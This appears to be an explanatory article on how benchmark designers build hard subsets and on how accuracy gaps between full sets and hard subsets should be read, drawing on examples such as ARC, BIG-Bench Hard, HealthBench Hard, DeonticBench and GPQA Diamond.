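# Accuracy gaps between full benchmarks and their hard subsets, and what they show about the reliability of language models in expert domains

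## What full sets, hard subsets and accuracy gaps are

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and a benchmark is a standardised test that researchers use to compare such models. Many benchmarks in medicine, law, science and finance have one score for all the questions and another for a smaller group that the designers picked out as harder. The score on the harder group is often far lower. Whether this drop means a model is unfit for expert work, as readers sometimes take it to, depends a good deal on what each score averages.

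An item is a question or task in a benchmark, together with its scoring rule. Most items have an answer key, which is the answer that counts as correct. The item's writers normally supply the key, and they sometimes get it wrong. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's answer agrees with the key. The full set is all the scored items in a benchmark. The hard subset is the part of the full set that the benchmark's designers selected as more difficult, and the remainder is all the other items. The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the full set minus its accuracy on the hard subset, in percentage points.

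The same terms apply to benchmarks that give partial credit. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 realistic tasks, each with 10 to 30 weighted criteria for a good reply. A grading model checks each reply against the criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best scores on the full sets were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of each set, they were 0.39 and 0.37, so the gaps were 12 and 13 points.

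### Why designers publish a hard subset

A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the top models score on 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by an estimate of the error in that gap, then converted the ratio into an index from 0 to 1. Values near 1 mean that the leaders are statistically indistinguishable. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. Their definition of saturation also requires the leaders to be close to the highest score that the test allows in practice. Models that score about the same as each other but low have stagnated instead.

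Several models now score above 90 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic and professional subjects. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report an MMLU score, and recent reports favour harder tests such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. A hard subset also leaves room for scores to improve, and it takes little work to make because the questions and answer keys are already written.

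*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) has 6,232 tasks on applying rules, drawn from US tax law, airline baggage policies, immigration appeals and state housing law. Its hard subsets together hold 251 of these tasks, about 4% of the total. Dou, Brena and colleagues give three reasons for the subsets. Harder tasks leave more room for scores to rise, running thousands of tasks is expensive, and an average over thousands of tasks can hide real differences between models.

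A hard subset can separate models that look nearly tied on the full set. Suppose a test has 5,000 items, 1,000 of them hard. Two models each get 80% of the other 4,000 right, but on the hard items one gets 30% and the other 40%. Their overall scores are 70% and 72%, only 2 points apart, while their scores on the hard subset are 10 points apart. The 4,000 easier items cost money to run but didn't help distinguish the two models.

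This only works while the hard subset stays reasonably large. On the 35 hard tax calculations in DeonticBench, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 44.4%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 60%. GPT-4.1's best score was 23.7%, but its interval extended to 37%, so the two intervals overlapped despite a difference of about 20 points. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in larger tests, which seems to be evidence against using small subsets, but that result is partly due to how their index is defined, because the error estimate in its denominator shrinks as a test grows.

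### The arithmetic of a gap

Let w be the hard subset's share of all items. Accuracy on the full set is then a weighted average of accuracy on its two parts:

A_full = w·A_hard + (1 − w)·A_rest

Here A_rest is accuracy on the remainder. Subtracting A_hard from both sides leaves (1 − w)·A_rest − (1 − w)·A_hard on the right, so

A_full − A_hard = (1 − w)(A_rest − A_hard)

The accuracy gap is therefore the difference in accuracy between the remainder and the hard subset, multiplied by 1 − w. Accuracy on the remainder is seldom reported, but readers can calculate it from w and the two published scores.

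The weaker of the two models above scored 70% on the 5,000 items and 30% on the 1,000 hard ones, so it got 3,500 items right in all and 300 of the hard ones. That leaves 3,200 correct answers among the other 4,000 items, or 80%. The accuracy gap is 70 − 30 = 40 points, and the difference between the remainder and the hard subset is 80 − 30 = 50 points. With w = 0.2, the identity also gives a gap of 0.8 × 50 = 40 points. The gap understates how differently the model performs on the two kinds of item because the full set includes the hard items, which lower the full-set score.

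Changing the mix of items in the test can change the gap even if the model stays the same. If the designers had written 2,500 hard items and 2,500 easier ones, and the model still scored 30% on the hard items and 80% on the easier ones, its full-set score would fall to 55% and the gap to 25 points. With only 500 hard items out of 5,000, the full-set score would be 75% and the gap 45 points.

Designers can also raise w by moving the line between hard and easy within the same 5,000 items. Suppose they add 1,000 more items to the hard subset, and the model scores 60% on those items. The full-set score stays at 70%, but accuracy on the enlarged hard subset rises to 45%, so the gap drops from 40 points to 25 even though the model hasn't changed.

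Real benchmarks vary in w by more than this. PRBench puts half its items in the hard subset, so the gaps of 12 and 13 points correspond to differences of about 24 and 26 points between the two halves, provided that the same model leads on both lists. In DeonticBench the share runs from 35 of 100 items for tax calculations down to 78 of 5,314 for housing law. A model that did 50 points worse on hard items than on the rest would show a gap of 32.5 points at the first of those shares and about 49 at the second. (Dou and colleagues publish scores for the hard subsets only, so their results contain no gap to compute. For three of the five domains they also use macro-F1, which averages over answer classes instead of items, and the identity does not hold exactly for a score of that sort.)

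A small w allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark on finding errors in chains of reasoning, has a hard subset of 700 of its 6,500 items, and nine models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on it. One of the four filters used to select the subset was whether GPT-4o-mini failed the original medical question. The selected items may be barely harder because answering a question is a different task from spotting a planted error in someone else's answer.

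### Harder successors, cleaned subsets and random subsets

The identity depends on every hard item also belonging to the full set. Other pairs of scores look similar but either lack this nesting or have it and serve another purpose.

A harder successor test, unlike a hard subset, consists of new items. Of the replacements for MMLU mentioned above, GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, while Humanity's Last Exam has its own questions. If a model scores 90% on MMLU and 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, the 40-point difference is not an accuracy gap, because w in the formula has no value here and the two tests differ in subject matter and question format as well as in difficulty.

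Designers also cut benchmarks down to improve their quality. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, chosen after a filter had removed poor or ambiguous tasks. Such a subset is not necessarily harder, and removing tasks that no correct answer could pass will, if anything, raise scores. Labels are an unreliable guide to a subset's difficulty. *PG-SFT* (2026) describes an evaluation on 89 of the 300 tasks, which combines a random sample of 50 with a "difficulty-screened" sample of 50 (11 tasks are in both). The screen favoured tasks that earlier systems had solved more often and more consistently, so the "difficulty-screened" sample leans towards easier tasks.

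Other subsets are meant only to save money. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, review 119 papers on this practice, which they call benchmark compression. The aim is to estimate the full-set result from fewer items while keeping the error below a small tolerance. Random sampling is the simplest method, and more elaborate ones pick representative items. In either case, a good subset has almost no accuracy gap from the full set. *ChartAct* (2026), a benchmark on reading interactive charts, has two variants of 1,440 cases each, and its makers cut each to 300. The pilot models' accuracy changed by an average of 0.06 points in one variant and 0.13 in the other, and their ranking stayed the same. Compression can work because many items in a benchmark give overlapping information about what a model can do, as *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) notes.

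A hard subset also saves money, but its score does not estimate the full-set score. Ling and colleagues' survey treats methods that keep the difficult items as a boundary case for roughly this reason, since the designers of those methods score the smaller test in its own right and do not try to recover the full-set result.

### The AI2 Reasoning Challenge

Benchmarks were split into easy and hard questions before today's chatbots existed. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams, mostly for pupils aged 8 to 13, and named the collection the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). Earlier tests built from school exams had bothered the team because simple programs could score most of the points, so progress on the easy questions was mistaken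 for progress on all of them.

To fix this, they ran two simple programs on every question. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that matched the question and an answer option. The other chose the option whose words appeared most often near the words of the question. Both programs failed on 2,590 questions, which became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. A question about what a barometer measures went into the Easy Set because many sentences on the web link barometers to air pressure. A question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it went into the Challenge Set. The answer is lustre, but "mineral" often appears near words like "hardness".

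A question's school grade had little to do with how difficult it was for these programs. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set, and the shares for other grades are almost as close, although the mix of easy and difficult questions differs from grade to grade.

Clark and colleagues then tested stronger systems on the 3,548 test questions. Of these, 1,172 were Challenge questions, so w is 0.33. They reported scores on the two sets separately, as percentages. The last two columns below follow from the identity.

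| System | Easy | Challenge | Both sets together | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGEM (checks whether retrieved sentences imply an answer) | 59.0 | 27.1 | 48.4 | 21.3 |
| BiDAF (reading comprehension) | 50.1 | 26.5 | 42.3 | 15.8 |
| TableILP (reasons over tables of science facts) | 36.2 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 6.1 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

None of the systems did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. Their gaps still range from 6 to 21 points, and all of that variation comes from their Easy Set scores. TableILP has a small gap because it did poorly on easy questions, and guessing has no gap. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model is good, and a system with a large gap may have learned to answer the easy questions while doing no worse than the others on the hard ones.

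The two programs used to pick the Challenge Set's questions inevitably scored low on it, at 1% and 2%. When the search program used a different collection of text, its score rose to 20%, not far below the score expected from guessing.

Language models have since come to score highly on the test, and part of the gap they once showed was due to how the questions were presented. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) compares two methods. In one, the model is given a single answer option at a time, and the evaluator picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the other, the model is given all the options together, as a pupil would be. Some questions can only be answered by comparing the options. If the question is which animal has the greatest mass, for example, nobody can judge "puppy" without knowing whether the alternative is a chicken or a horse. Borchmann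 estimates that 31% of Challenge questions need this kind of comparison, against 21% of Easy ones. Showing the options together raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on the Challenge Set from 64% to 93%, and in the most extreme case it cut the difference between the two sets to a sixth of its original size. Some research on pretrained models still scores each option separately, including the ARC results in *MIRA* (2026).

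An accuracy gap can have three sources. The hard items may require more knowledge or better reasoning. The selection rule may itself create some of the gap, as in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), where the main hard subset consists of the items that at least one of the seven tested models got wrong. The items and their grading may also be flawed. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a finance benchmark, only 372 of the 1,437 hard items retain enough context to be answerable on their own.

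## Hard subsets defined by what models get wrong

The easiest way to make a hard subset is to run some models on the full set and keep the items they get wrong. This rule is a failure filter, and the models it uses are its filter panel. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge used a failure filter with two simple programs as its panel. Newer benchmarks use language models instead, often the best available, so their hard subsets often contain items that leading models got wrong when the designers ran them.

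### The settings of a failure filter

Besides choosing the panel, designers decide how many attempts each model gets and how many must fail before an item counts as hard. Suppose every attempt at an item succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. A rule that keeps the item if at least one of n attempts fails keeps it with probability 1 − pⁿ, while a rule that requires all n to fail keeps it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

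The two rules pick very different items. DeonticBench, the benchmark on tax, airline, housing and immigration rules, flags a task if any of six attempts fails. A task that the panel solves nine times out of ten therefore has a 47% chance of being flagged, since 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47. MedPRMBench's hard subset includes only items whose original question GPT-4o-mini failed on all eight attempts. A question that it solves half the time would pass that filter once in 256, and one that it solves a tenth of the time would pass 43% of the time. A subset of items that "models fail on" can therefore include items that strong models usually get right, or consist mostly of items that one weak model almost never does.

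The independence assumption is too strong, because a model that misreads a question once will tend to misread it again. Eight attempts by one model therefore reveal less than one attempt each by eight models.

Many designers require only that roughly a majority of models get a question wrong. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, excluded questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard selects programming tasks using a low solve rate together with task features such as solution length.

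It also matters whether people check the items that survive. An item with a wrong answer key easily passes a failure filter, because a model that gives the right answer counts as failing. Strict rules don't prevent this, since if every good model knows the right answer, all their attempts are marked wrong.

### BIG-Bench Hard and its replacement

BIG-Bench contains more than 200 tasks from hundreds of researchers. In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues picked out 23 tasks on which no earlier language model had beaten the average human rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard. They selected whole tasks, such as tracking objects that people swap or evaluating logical expressions, so the subset includes each task's easier questions as well as its harder ones.

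Much of the difficulty went away in the same paper when Suzgun and colleagues changed the prompts. Earlier evaluators had asked for the answer directly. When the models were given worked examples with the reasoning written out, OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. The earlier scores used to select the tasks had therefore understated what the models could do.

By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had stopped reporting their scores on it. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) list weaknesses the benchmark had from the start. Eight of the 23 tasks offered only two possible answers and another five offered at most five, so guessing alone earned a good score. Some tasks had shortcuts. In one, the model had to name the shape drawn by a series of commands, and the answer was a triangle whenever there were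 three line commands. The questions were also short, about 700 characters on average, and required few steps of reasoning.

Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a new one that tests similar skills. They made each new task harder until two reference models from Google, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini model trained to reason at length, both scored below 70% on it. Because they used model failures to guide the writing of new tasks, the result is a harder successor to the original benchmark rather than a hard subset of it.

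To make the logical expressions harder, the team first wrote much longer ones, but accuracy hardly changed. The reference model was treating each expression as a line of Python code, so the extra length was no obstacle. The team then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with statements like "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", and that approach no longer worked.

The new tasks were also hard for models outside the panel. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 54.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model not trained specifically for reasoning, averaged 23.9%. Kazemi and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean over tasks, which a very low score on any one task pulls down sharply. By that measure the two models score 44.8% and 9.8%. They also acknowledge that the choice of reference models biases the benchmark towards the mistakes those models make. For example, if the Gemini model in the panel had not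 used Python, the team might have stopped at the long expressions and produced a task that is easy for any model that does use it.

### HealthBench Hard

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health. A model writes the next reply in each, and a second model grades it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the grader uses a list of criteria for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria across the benchmark, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum possible. Some criteria carry negative points, so a reply can lose credit for what it includes.

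HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 HealthBench conversations that were especially difficult for the leading models of the time, and OpenAI offered it as a target for later models. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), an evaluation of a medical assistant, used only this subset, partly to save money and partly because of its "relevance for high-stakes scenarios". It describes the conversations as clinically complex and ambiguous, with average model scores often near zero. Clinical complexity is one explanation for the low scores, but models can also score low on a conversation because its criteria are unusually demanding or because the grader applies them badly.

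Difficulty in this sense isn't concentrated in mental health, at least. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used clinicians' judgements to find the 610 conversations in HealthBench that concern mental health, and 119 of them are in the Hard subset. That is 19.5%, against 20% for HealthBench as a whole. (The 119 now serve as a hard subset of their own, HealthBench-Psych-Hard, and making it took no new filtering.)

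The table gives scores for three older models, which OpenAI published in 2025, and for three newer ones, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). None of the scores include the length adjustment described below. The last two columns are calculated from the other two, with a hard share of w = 0.2.

| Model | Full set | Hard subset | Accuracy gap | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
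| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 33.9 | 50.3 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 28.2 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 33.8 | 24.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 31.1 | 24.5 | 61.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 34.2 | 22.7 | 62.6 |

GPT-4o scored 0.0 on the hard conversations, but OpenAI's scoring code turns a negative average into zero. The model may well have lost more points than it gained, in which case its true gap is larger than 32.

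Between GPT-4o and o3, the hard score rose by about 32 points and the score on the remainder by 27, so the gap narrowed only slightly. Since then it has narrowed by another 5.5 points, mostly because the score on the remainder fell. That drop is not good evidence of a decline in medical ability, because long replies tend to score higher by having more chances to meet a criterion, and the newest models write fairly short ones.

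OpenAI now adjusts scores for reply length. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points on the full set and 3.92 on the hard subset. Shorter replies gain points at the same rate. With the adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scores 58.3 on the full set and 36.6 on the hard subset, which narrows its gap to 21.7 points. GPT-5.5 writes longer replies, and its gap widens from 24.6 to 25.0. These shifts are small, but they're about as large as the differences in gap between several of the newer models.

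The hard subset does show progress that is mostly lost in the full set's average. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the adjusted score rose by 3.5 points on the hard subset and 1.3 on the full set. The hard subset makes up a fifth of the conversations but accounted for about half of the full-set gain.

OpenAI believes that HealthBench scores are approaching a noise ceiling, above which differences in score reflect the grading more than the replies. If the ceiling for the full set is around 60, then 100 is not achievable on the hard subset either, and a score of 37 is closer to the maximum than it looks, though how much closer is unclear.

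OpenAI recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, for tracking the strongest models. Its tasks come from clinicians' work and were filtered less strictly for model failures. Conversations that were difficult for recent OpenAI models are about 3.5 times as common in the test as in the pool of 15,079 candidates. GPT-6 Astra scores 64.7 on it after the length adjustment, higher than on HealthBench. A new test made with difficult items doesn't necessarily produce lower scores than an old one, because the grading criteria are also new.

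### PRBench and MedAgentsBench

PRBench, Scale AI's set of professional tasks in finance and law, uses a much lower difficulty cutoff for its hard subsets, which contain half of the tasks in each field (300 of 600 in finance and 250 of 500 in law). Mostly for this reason, its gaps of 12 and 13 points are about half the size of GPT-6 Astra's on HealthBench.

Astra's unadjusted score is 28 points lower on HealthBench's hard conversations than on the rest, close to the gaps of 24 and 26 points for the leaders on PRBench. Because these are different models on different tests, the comparison shows only that the gaps are similar in size.

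MedAgentsBench (2025) returns to questions with one correct answer. It draws on existing medical question sets that were close to saturation, including licensing-exam questions, and keeps 862 questions that fewer than half of its panel of models answered correctly. The purpose was to build a hard subset for ranking methods. A majority rule suits this purpose because a question that nearly every model misses is as useless for ranking as one that nearly every model gets right.

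### DeonticBench

Dou and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they built DeonticBench's hard subsets. Most of the process depends on Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. A model can translate the statute and the facts of the case into a Prolog program, which a solver runs to get the answer, instead of answering the question directly.

For the filter, o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote two programs for every task, which made 37,392 programs for the 6,232 tasks. The filter flagged a task as potentially hard if any of its six programs failed. Human reviewers then checked the flagged tasks in several rounds and removed the noisy or ambiguous ones. The paper doesn't report how many tasks the filter flagged or how many the reviewers removed.

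Dou and colleagues held back some of the surviving tasks for evaluation in the hard subsets and returned the others to the main pool, so that training on the pool would include difficult examples too. The main pool therefore contains tasks that passed the same filter and review as those in the hard subsets, and comparing scores on the two would understate the contrast between hard and easy tasks.

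Before the hard subset was chosen, DeonticBench had already excluded some tasks that o3 could not solve. Every task in the benchmark comes with a reference program, which o3 wrote for most of them. If the program failed to run or gave an answer that disagreed with the key, o3 got a second try, and the team discarded the task if that also failed. Tasks counted as hard only if at least one program failed, but they all had at least one working program, so none is strictly beyond a 2025 model. The discarded tasks may have been the hardest of all.

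The next table gives the best score in each domain across all models and prompt styles. Scores are accuracy for tax calculations and airline fees, and macro-F1 for the other three domains.

| Domain | All tasks | Hard tasks | Mean length of reference program, all tasks | Same, hard tasks | Best hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | 100 | 35 | 945 | 1,236 | 45.8 (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
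| Tax claims, true or false | 276 | 30 | 361 | 453 | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 880 | 1,034 | 95.5 (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Housing law | 5,314 | 78 | 1,350 | 680 | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 884 | 956 | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) |

Program length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. GPT-5.2-Codex is a coding model. Among the general-purpose models, o3 scored highest on tax calculations (44.4) and airline fees (90.8). The table has no column for full-set scores because Dou and colleagues don't report any, and we can't rule out from the paper that models also do poorly on the ordinary tasks.

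In four domains, the hard tasks have reference programs that are 8% to 31% longer. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that the hard tasks need more complex reasoning. This is useful evidence because the filter didn't select for length, but a longer program also has more places for a programming error, and the filter counted those errors as failures. In housing law, by contrast, the hard tasks have programs half as long as the average and statutes about a quarter as long, yet the best model scored only 46.8.

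The housing questions are also all yes-or-no, so a coin toss would score about 50 if the answers were evenly split. GPT-5.2 scored 17.4 when it answered them directly, without writing a program. A model that didn't know the law would score near 50, so a score this low means that GPT-5.2 kept choosing the answer the key rejects. Perhaps the questions lead models to misread the statutes in a particular way. Dou and colleagues analyzed the hardest cases, where three models failed on every attempt, and attributed over 90% of the housing errors to the wrong rule. But they judged errors against the reference program, so a mistake in the key would look the same as a mistake by the model.

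Whether a task counts as "hard" can depend heavily on how the evaluator writes the prompt, as the airline fee tasks show. Without examples in the prompt, o3 solved 18.5% of the hard tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 2.5%. With a few worked examples, they solved 90.8% and 77.9%. Both models were on the panel used to filter the tasks. A report that calls these tasks hard for o3 should also say that o3 solves most of them when given a few examples. On the tax calculations, however, examples lowered o3's accuracy from 44.4% to 15.2%.

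The hard subset for immigration appeals differs from the full set in more than difficulty. It includes all 11 appeals from 2022, which make up less than 5% of the full set, and none of the 24 from 2025. Dou and colleagues also balanced the subset so that half of its appeals were ones that had succeeded.

A failed task can be a wrong answer or what Dou and colleagues call an abstention, an output that the evaluator can't score, such as a program that crashes or runs out of time. They count abstentions as wrong, which for yes-or-no tasks means recording the opposite of the correct answer. Wrong answers account for a large part of the failures in every domain. Models abstain less when they answer directly than when they write programs, but they give more wrong answers. The hard score treats the two kinds of failure alike, but the difference would matter to a tax office, because someone can see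 a crash and take over the case but may not notice when a program runs smoothly and gives the wrong tax bill.

### Yandex's expert benchmarks

Model failures can also guide which subjects a benchmark covers, before any questions are written. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, describes two such benchmarks, one in medicine and one in law, under the name ExpertFactsQA. They grew out of a broader test of factual knowledge, on which the team noticed that specialised professional subjects were a weak point.

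The team started from anonymised questions that people had put to Yandex's assistant, favouring common topics on which the assistant's current model makes serious errors. Several models from Yandex and other developers answered them, so that the test would not focus on one model's weaknesses. Doctors and lawyers looked for factual errors in the answers and wrote new questions based on those errors. A second expert then answered each new question without seeing the first expert's answer. If the two disagreed, a third resolved the disagreement and rewrote the question or the answer key if necessary.

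This checking changed about 20% of the questions, often because the wording was ambiguous or left out a condition, even though the question writers were specialists who knew they were writing test questions. DeonticBench's reviewers also removed ambiguous tasks, but reading a question with the answer key at hand is a weaker check than answering it without the key, because a plausible answer is easy to agree with.

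Yandex's own model scored 63.6% in medicine and 49.6% in law. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a larger Chinese model, scored 60.7% and 40.5%. All the models in this comparison were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. ExpertFactsQA has no easier part, so a gap can't be calculated, as with DeonticBench. The experts in each field chose which errors to write about, so the 14-point difference between the Yandex model's scores in medicine and law isn't evidence that it knows less law.

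### The case for failure filters, and what they depend on

Cost is the obvious argument, and a failure filter also saves experts' time, since they need to check only the tasks that it flags.

Perhaps a better argument is that people are bad at guessing which questions models will get wrong. School grade barely predicted which science questions the programs of 2018 failed. The Gemini model was no less accurate on longer logical expressions. A designer who picked housing questions by the length of the statute would have missed many that models fail. Running the models reveals which questions they fail and shows developers weaknesses they can work on, which is what Yandex wanted.

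However, the observations go out of date. BIG-Bench Hard kept its name for years after its tasks had become easy. HealthBench Hard still consists of the 1,000 conversations OpenAI chose before any of the newer models in the table above existed. A designer can rerun the filter on newer models, but that produces a different subset, and its scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the old one.

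Scores on filtered items also don't reflect performance in ordinary use. OpenAI builds its safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it says the tests' "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

The choice of models for the panel matters as much as the date. Kazemi and colleagues warn that their reference models may not be fairly comparable with other models, because the tasks were made harder for the reference models in particular. *MedPRMBench*, which has only one model on its panel, calls its hard subset a "model-dependent stress test".

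The hard subsets of DeonticBench may be biased against GPT-5.2, which scored lower than the older GPT-5.1 in four of the five domains, for instance by 41.1 to 46.8 in housing law and by 58.3 to 71.5 on immigration appeals. Dou and colleagues conclude that better general reasoning doesn't translate directly into better performance on their tasks. But GPT-5.2 was on the panel of models used to select the hard tasks and GPT-5.1 wasn't, so the subsets include tasks that are there only because GPT-5.2 failed them. The bias can't be overwhelming, because o3 was also on the panel and still did better than any other general-purpose model on tax calculations and airline fees. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since the subsets have only 28 to 80 tasks each. Running the filter again with GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-5.2 would show how much of GPT-5.1's lead remains.

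## Hard subsets defined by human performance or by features of the task

A failure filter selects the items that particular models got wrong at a particular time. For a longer-lasting definition of difficulty, designers can test the questions on people and keep the ones they find hard, or rank items by a property of the task, such as how many steps the solution takes. Neither method depends on a panel of models, so the definition doesn't go out of date as models improve. However, items chosen this way may be no harder for a model than the rest.

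### GPQA and its Diamond subset

GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a PhD in the subject or were working towards one wrote the questions. Two other experts in the subject and three non-experts, who were highly educated in other fields, then tried to answer each question. The non-experts could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

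Rein and colleagues wanted questions for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A good question for this research has an answer that experts agree on but non-experts can't work out or look up.

The benchmark has three nested sets of questions. The extended set has 546 questions. The Diamond set has 198, which both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The main set has 448, selected using looser versions of both conditions. The table gives accuracy in rounded percentages. GPT-4 saw a few worked examples before answering.

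| Set | Questions | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | 546 | 65 | 34 | 39 |
| Main | 448 | 72 | 30 | 40 |
| Diamond | 198 | 81 | 22 | 39 |

(Experts score below 100% on Diamond because a question could still qualify if an expert missed it and then recognised their own mistake.)

GPT-4's accuracy on Diamond was about the same as on the two larger sets. Diamond has 198 questions, which makes the 95% interval about 7 points either way, so there could still be a small gap. From the largest of the three sets to Diamond, non-experts' accuracy fell by 12 points and experts' rose by 16.

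The human scores also exaggerate how different the Diamond questions are. If non-experts had the same chance p of getting each question in the extended set right, keeping only the questions that at most one of three non-experts got right would lower their accuracy on those questions to p/(1 + 2p). For p = 0.34 this is 20%, close to the 22% in the table. The filter could therefore have produced the whole drop by keeping questions on which the non-experts were unlucky. Measuring how hard the Diamond questions are for non-experts would require giving them to new non-experts.

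The choice of human baseline matters when people compare models with experts. On its *CritPt Benchmark* page, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis describes GPQA Diamond as the most challenging 198 questions and gives scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but those figures are for the extended set. A model that scored 75% on Diamond would be above the 65% baseline but below the 81% that experts scored on Diamond itself. According to Scale AI, the best models have since caught up with people on GPQA, so the choice of baseline now matters mostly for reading older comparisons.

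### How far human and model difficulty agree

GPT-4's results on GPQA come from one model and one test. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared how difficult questions are for humans and for models, using existing results from 4,354 to 5,870 models on each of six datasets. The results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran openly available models on the same tests. The datasets included AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) questions, BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

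To rank the questions they used an item response model, a statistical tool from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each item is at the same time. In the version they chose, the Rasch model, the chance that a model with ability θ answers an item with difficulty β correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues then sorted each dataset by difficulty and divided it into ten equal bins. As a check, they tested models from the Qwen3 family, which were not used in the ranking, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest.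 Items that are hard for one large group of models are therefore generally hard for other models too.

Agreement with human measures was much weaker. Kordi and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when the orders are reversed. The highest was 0.56, between model difficulty and answer length in MATH. The correlation between model difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH, although both contain mathematics problems. The correlation with answer length was negative in GPQA's extended set (−0.17) and in MMLU-Pro (−0.28), where questions with longer answers were, if anything, easier for models.

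For ARC, the available measures of difficulty also included school grade, experts' difficulty ratings, and two scales of the kind of thinking a question requires. All had weak positive correlations with model difficulty. School grade had been a poor guide to difficulty for the programs of 2018 and remained one for language models.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. That is probably right, but their correlations may overstate the difference because none of the human measures counts how many people got a question right. Grade levels and answer lengths are rough substitutes, and a poor substitute would correlate weakly with model difficulty even if people and models struggled with the same questions.

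The leaderboard had also narrowed the range of difficulty before Kordi and colleagues started. It used only the Challenge questions from ARC and only the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH. Correlations tend to shrink when the easy end of a scale is missing, just as height predicts basketball success less well among professionals than among the general public.

Wrong answer keys also add to the disagreement, because the item response model assigns a high difficulty to questions with wrong keys, while a teacher who rates the same questions sees nothing difficult in them. The thousands of models are less varied than one might expect from their number, because many leaderboard entries were modified copies of a few popular models.

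Other items are easy for people but hard for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that people can solve easily, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. Even the top five models missed some, getting 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues picked the starting prompts partly for how surprising a failure would be, so these rates don't show how often models fail on simple tasks in general.

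### Training on easy or hard items

Which items a benchmark includes might not matter much if training at one level of difficulty also improved models' performance at other levels. Earlier studies disagreed on whether this happens. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions answered hard questions nearly as well as models trained on hard ones, while other teams found that training on hard examples worked better.

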